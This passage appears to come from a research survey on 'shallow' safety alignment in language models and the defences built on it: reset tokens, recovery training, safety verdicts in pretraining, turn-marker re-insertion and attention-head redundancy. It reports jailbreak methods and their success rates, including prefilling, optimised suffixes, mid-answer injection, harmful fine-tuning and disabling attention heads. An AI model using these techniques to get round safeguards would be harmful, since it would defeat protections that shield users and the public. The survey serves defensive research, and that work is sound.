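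The model learns to output a special reset token when its answer turns harmful, and then start again. The software that serves the model removes everything up to that token from the response, so the user sees only the new answer. The deleted text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer replacement.

Training has two stages. In the first, a safety classifier finds a harmful opening, and the model learns to follow it with the reset token and a safe answer. The second stage uses DPO. In some pairs, the preferred response resets instead of continuing a harmful answer, and in others it finishes a safe answer instead of resetting into a harmful one. After the first stage alone, the Llama-3-8B model used the reset token on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts, compared with 49.9% after the second.

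Zhang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on the same data without backtracking. With no attack, backtracking reduced unsafe answers to harmful requests from 5.2% to 1.5%. It reduced the success rate of prefilling from 85.0% to 2.6%, and that of optimised suffixes from 62.5% to 16.5%. An attack they designed to suppress the reset token at every position succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the model without backtracking. An automated attack that adapts jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded more often, at 37.0%, perhaps because its long prompts were unlike anything in training.

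Resets waste computation. On the safety test prompts, users would wait about a second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. The researchers take the high reset rate as a sign that the model sometimes deletes safe text, although it almost never reset on ordinary tasks. More fundamentally, the method assumes that a company controls the output and stops users from interfering with the reset token. Anyone running the model on their own computer could block the token or read the deleted text.

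Starting over is also wasteful if a long and useful answer contains one harmful sentence. In a successor paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to issue a command that deletes only the last $x$ tokens and then to continue from there. They cite Qi and colleagues on shallow safety and class Qi's method as a kind of reset, which isn't quite right, because Qi's model turns to a refusal without deleting anything.

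The models first learn from 300,000 examples in which a harmful passage interrupts a good answer. Reinforcement learning follows, in which a second language model critiques each finished answer. A safe answer earns a reward of 1, as does deleting a harmful passage and replacing it well. The penalty is 1 for leaving harmful text in place, 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and 0.2 for a failed correction. This comes close to the kind of objective that Young called for because it rewards recovery as well as answers that were safe throughout, but the reward comes at the end of the answer rather than at each position.

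On one set of harmful queries, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered harmfully 27% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 1% of the time after the full method. The success rate of an attack that inserts harmful text into the middle of an answer fell from 81% to 3%. Reinforcement learning without backtracking lowered it only to 61%. However, this attack is a fairly easy test for the method because the inserted text closely resembles the supervised training examples.

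When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion command at test time, harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% of the instruction-tuned model in the same comparison. The training therefore makes the user safer mostly because the model deletes harmful text after writing it. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning also makes a model less likely to write harmful text in the first place, but this result supports that idea only modestly. The reward may be part of the reason, because a model that writes something harmful and deletes it cleanly is rewarded as highly as one that never writes it.

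### Depth without recovery examples

Researchers have also used Qi's idea to judge training methods that don't use recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, from May 2026, sorts pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer is already closer to the safe one. DPO then runs in three stages, each using the previous stage's model as its new reference. To see how deep the effect goes, the researchers measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of the token at each position in 200 unsafe answers.

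Unlike KL divergence, this number shows the direction of the change. It is positive when training has made the unsafe token less likely. The increase from 3.3 to 9.0 at positions 20 to 100 means a typical unsafe token went from about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model to about 8,000 times less likely.

Resistance to prefilling improved less. Compared with standard DPO, the attack's success rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama-3-8B, even though total suppression roughly tripled on both. One possible reason is that the probability an unsafe token loses can go to another unsafe wording instead of to a refusal. Moving the reference point at each stage also lets the model drift further from where it began, and some of the extra suppression may only reflect that drift. Measuring suppression helps locate the effect of training, but it can't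 replace an attack test.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that developers should begin safety training even earlier, during pretraining. They cite Qi's paper, which their co-author Kaifeng Lyu also worked on, for the concern that safety training added only after pretraining may stay shallow. They don't think that removing dangerous material from the pretraining data is enough either.

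To test this, they built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They removed every training statement that went from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it, but kept those that went from a drug to its effects. A small model trained on this data could still infer the drug from the effect, and prefilling got it to answer harmful questions 30.6% of the time. Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73.5% to 53.9%.

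Their alternative is to put safety checks into the pretraining text. After every passage of up to about 100 words, a small classifier adds a verdict on whether the passage was safe, and an unsafe verdict ends the text. The model learns to write these verdicts itself and to stop after an unsafe one. If an attacker prefills a harmful opening, the model therefore still checks the text a few sentences later. In the artificial world, this reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to 7.6% without lowering accuracy on safe questions.

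Li and colleagues then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real text. They compared models that practised the verdicts from pretraining onwards with models that learned them only afterwards. Starting early raised the share of unsafe answers that a model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, and made the models harder to break with prefilling and optimised suffixes. The early-start models also kept the verdicts for longer under harmful fine-tuning, which quickly erased verdicts learned only after pretraining. This supports the claim that post-training alone is too shallow, at least for small models.

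But the protection against fine-tuning relied on the company's help. In the main test, the company mixed about 30 of its own training examples into the customer's data and forced each answer to open with a verdict, which is a defensive use of prefilling. After harmful fine-tuning, the model answered harmfully 7.0% of the time with both measures, compared with 79.5% without them. An attacker who controls the weights can remove even a habit the model practised throughout pretraining.

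### AI companies and prefilling

A company can also block the most direct attack by not letting users write the start of an answer. Anthropic used to let users do this. Its developer guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, online in July 2025, recommends prefilling to skip preambles and enforce output formats. The security risk was already public by then. Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 research in which prefilling attacks had a 100% success rate against commercial models, including Claude.

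Newer Claude models no longer accept prefilled answers. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents, describes the restriction as applying to Claude 4.6 and later models. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a user's complaint posted on a Google developer forum in June, includes the error message: "This model does not support assistant message prefill." The message doesn't include a reason, so the change is not evidence that Qi's paper influenced Anthropic. Blocking prefills stops attackers from writing a harmful opening into the model's answer themselves, but they can still use optimised suffixes and repeated sampling, and it doesn't protect models whose weights anyone can download.

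## The view that token depth is the wrong thing to fix

Recovery examples, reset tokens and early safety training are all meant to extend a model's refusals further into its answers. Some researchers doubt that this distance is what matters. Most of them build on Qi's paper and accept its experiments, but they think that counting tokens from the start of an answer is a poor way to describe the weakness, or that the effects of training for greater depth won't last.

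### Harmful text beyond the trained depth

Qi's recipe never shows a model more than 100 harmful tokens before the refusal, so an attacker could prefill more. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. (This is Jiawei Zhang, then at ByteDance, not the Zhang who led the backtracking paper.) They took the harmful text from a model they had deliberately misaligned and had each tested model continue it. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused after 500 harmful tokens. The last two rows are Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedies.

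| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qi-style recovery training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Re-inserting the turn marker | 90.8% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Reading the internal state at the marker | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

They argue that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer, which starts an arms race between longer attacks and deeper training. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. However, they only infer that this model is deeply aligned, so the result is weak evidence about recovery training.

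For the first two rows, they counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that changed the subject, or refused after 60 tokens, would count as having failed, and a harmful sentence containing "I cannot" would count as a refusal. In the last row, a "refusal" means that a classifier raised an alarm, whatever the model would have written next. The percentages are therefore not comparable with the attack success rates in Qi's paper, where GPT-4 judged the harmfulness of the whole answer.

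Even so, the rise from 0.4% to 58.1% is a large effect at five times the greatest depth in Qi's recipe. It fits Qi's finding that recovery carries over to greater depths but weakens with depth. An attacker who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer also needs the model's help less than one who can supply five. Qi and colleagues had conceded that later attacks might adapt to their methods, which they called an initial step.

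Two other results are harder to answer. After only 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the Qi-style Gemma model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi's group had found that harmless fine-tuning did little damage to their retrained Llama, but they tested it with direct requests. Fine-tuning may have left the opening refusal in place and removed the ability to refuse later in a response. Recovery training also failed to protect Gemma against AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the request. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained model, compared with 92% against the original.

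Zhang and colleagues base their alternative on the special marker that separates the user's turn from the assistant's in the chat format. In ordinary safety training, refusals come straight after this marker, so the researchers suspected that the model's safety behaviour becomes tied to it. If so, inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer should bring that behaviour back, now with the harmful text in the model's context.

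Their first method does this at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. The software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these tokens contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. The method needs no training and raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 harmful tokens.

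The second method skips the extra writing. It takes the model's internal state $s$ at the inserted marker, a long list of numbers, and computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w \cdot s + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Qi's constrained objective, and $w$ and $b$ come from training on about 600,000 labelled states. Across several model families, this simple classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. It did much worse when it read the state at the last ordinary token instead. At the marker, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart at the start of an answer and became easier to separate as it went on. Refusals fade with depth, in other words, while the information that would justify them gets clearer.

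A classifier with that much training data can find information that the model never uses when it picks its next word. Re-inserting the marker is better evidence because it tests whether the model itself refuses. On a distilled DeepSeek model, the classifier still caught nearly everything but re-insertion worked less well, so that model seems to detect harm without acting on it.

These results support Qi's diagnosis but challenge the remedy. If safety training acts mainly at the start of an answer, making the model treat the middle as a new start should restore its refusals, and it does. But like backtracking, the method works only where a company controls the software that runs the model.

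### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, whose theory of shallowness was discussed earlier, also tests what happens when a short harmful passage appears after a refusal has begun. On the aligned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B models, the passage turned the answer harmful more than 75% of the time. Bochen Lyu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is a model's tendency to continue whatever it has just been writing, and that the start of an answer is only one place to exploit it.

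They propose training on these disturbed answers. For each refusal, their procedure tries inserting a harmful passage at 32 random positions and picks the position where the current model most favours continuing the harmful text over returning to a refusal. It then trains the model to refuse from there. The table compares attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after this training and after two other kinds.

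| Further training | Mid-refusal, 25 tokens | Mid-refusal, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Qi-style recovery | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Disturbed refusals | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Qi-style training had already removed most of the problem, although its examples never include a harmful passage inside a refusal. This version was also less varied than the original, because every harmful opening was exactly 50 tokens long instead of a random length. Training on disturbed refusals removed most of what remained, and the pattern was similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Against prefilling, training on disturbed refusals had no consistent advantage over Qi's method, and on Gemma it did worse at every prefill length.

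The first row also suggests that the attack adds little to what an attacker can already do. Writing into the middle of an answer requires the same access as prefilling, and without recovery training the two attacks succeeded about equally often. The mid-refusal attack matters mainly as a test of defences that guard only the opening. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuning attack that leaves the opening refusal in place also defeats such defences.

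Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, reached a similar view in the same month as Lyu's group. They describe shallow safety as a special case of a wider weixness, in which a few tokens injected at any step can change how safely a model behaves afterwards. They too train on answers disturbed partway through, and report that this also helps against attacks on the opening. Li and Kim had similarly argued in 2025 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, that recovery examples don't address the root problem and work poorly against harmful content in the middle or at the end of an answer.

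Part of this disagreement is about words. Qi's deep alignment already includes recovery from a harmful start, and the newer papers extend this goal to any point in an answer. If "depth" means the number of harmful tokens a model can recover from, Lyu's result shows that it is an incomplete measure, because the text before the harmful passage also affects recovery. But the remedy is still a kind of recovery training, with more varied examples.

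Position does seem to matter within an answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied models that comply after a prefilled opening even though their internal states still represent the request as harmful. Strengthening that internal signal over the first half of the response restored as many refusals as strengthening it throughout. Strengthening it over the second half restored almost none, and strengthening it at the first token alone recovered only 9%. The signal therefore matters early in the response, but not only at the first token. Because the experiment used prefilling, it doesn't show whether a disturbance later in an answer would also be followed by a stretch where the signal matters most.

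Park and Kim also measured how closely a model's internal states line up with its "refusal direction", the direction along which its states for harmful and harmless requests differ. This measure did not predict how well the model would resist injected text. The result seems at odds with *Any-Depth Alignment*, where internal states identified harm almost perfectly, but that paper tested whether internal states show that the text so far is harmful, while Park and Kim tested whether they predict what the model will do next. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* makes a similar distinction, reporting that the harm signal is excellent for detecting harm but gives only partial control over refusal.

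### Depth inside the network

Token position is only one way to locate safety behaviour. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, borrowed Qi's title and looked inside the network instead. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token position to another, and Llama-3-8B has 1,024 of them. Huang's group scored each head by

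$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $O_h$ is the head's output at the last token of the request and $r$ is the refusal direction. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads and used another model to judge the answers. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a harmful request that it had refused before. The score ignores sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal also ranks high, and the switching-off test is the more convincing part. That test has a limit as well, because with around 200 heads off, the models' answers became very short or incoherent.

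The remedy resembles Qi's training, without using the harmful openings. It keeps the same 256 harmful instructions and the same weighting between safety and ordinary examples, but randomly disables half of the heads each time the model is trained on a refusal. This prevents refusal from depending entirely on a small group of heads. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, four versions of automated jailbreak attacks succeeded 38% to 100% of the time before this training and at most 0.7% of the time after it. The weakest result was on Qwen2-7B, where one attack still succeeded 21% of the time. Over-refusal changed by less than 2.5 percentage points on all four models.

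Huang and colleagues credit these gains to the wider spread of safety across heads, but their main results compare the retrained models only with the originals. Comparing them with a model trained on the same refusals with every head switched on would show how much of the gain comes from spreading and how much from extra training. The results also don't show whether the retrained models can recover after a long prefill, so they don't establish that spreading safety across heads makes it deeper in Qi's sense.

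Other researchers have found even tighter concentration. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one study in which 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the measured effect on safety, and another in which changing a single neuron got past a model's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the training method affects this concentration. They trained three base models to refuse in three ways: by imitating example answers, by imitating answers with written reasoning about safety, and by ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

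| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
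| Qwen3-8B, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

To find out which components produced the refusals, they swapped the models' internal activity between harmful and harmless requests and watched how the outcome changed. They also pushed the models' internal states towards or away from refusal. None of the methods had all three properties they wanted: refusal spread over many components, safety that doesn't reduce general ability, and behaviour that a small edit can correct.

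The Gemma models show why these properties can conflict. After ORPO, refusal was spread fairly evenly over the components examined. The model resisted nearly every attack but refused almost a third of harmless questions, and adjusting a single head didn't fix the over-refusal. If many components can each sustain a refusal, editing one won't change much, and Huang's training is meant to create that redundancy.

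The same models also give a reason not to treat spreading refusal over more components as the goal, because it evidently doesn't make a model robust by itself. Gemma trained by imitation had a similarly even structure, yet 44.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against it, compared with 3.4% after ORPO.

I would not read the three-way conflict as a general law, though.

The experiment covers nine models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None had Qi-style training, and the ORPO models were trained on a somewhat different dataset. The drawback Nguyen and colleagues stress for the reasoning-trained models is the extra computation needed to write out the reasoning, which isn't one of their three properties.

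An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the first tokens in its answer are also the first it generates. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in tokens over a series of steps, not necessarily in reading order. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports experiments that fixed a refusing or agreeing phrase at different places in the answer before the first step. The phrase had more influence near the beginning, but it strongly affected safety elsewhere too. Since both the order of generation and the position in the text matter in these models, counting tokens from the left captures only part of what "early" means.

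### Using the opening as a checkpoint

*ShallowDefend* accepts that the opening of an answer decides the rest, and makes use of this. Qiyao Ma and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, and Microsoft Research train a model to begin each reply by briefly assessing what the user wants, then state whether it will comply or refuse, and then write the answer. They aim to defend against multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

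Because the model states its decision explicitly, the researchers can score it without using a second model to judge the answer. They know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so the reward is 1 if the model's final decision is correct and it then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of this version. "Format only" means the researchers asked for the assessment and decision but did no training.

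| Model | Safe replies, average of five tests | Safe replies, human-written attacks | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
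| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

With the same training data, the best competing defence averaged 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. Average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed. The main drawback is severe over-refusal, with both trained models refusing more than half of the harmless requests on XSB. Human-written attacks also still succeeded against Llama about 40% of the time.

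Most of the safety gain comes from the decision. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and the model did worse than the original Llama against human-written attacks. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision reduced safety much less. KL divergence between the trained model and the format-only model rose through the assessment, peaked near the decision and then fell. The effect of safety training was therefore still concentrated in one part of the output, a little later than in Qi's models.

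In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) defend concentration for a different reason. They argue that only a few tokens in a model's output matter for safety, so training should change the model's predictions only for those tokens. They want to avoid the loss of general ability that often comes with safety training.

If an attacker can write the single early decision that a defence depends on, the defence has the same problem that Qi identified. Ma and colleagues found that overwriting this decision could make a reply either safer or less safe, although training made the reply somewhat harder to change. None of their five main safety tests uses prefilling, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence as an open problem. A company that controls the start of every reply can prevent such overwriting, but it would still face the disguised requests that concerned Yuan's group, because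 the model may decide to comply before the purpose of a request is clear.
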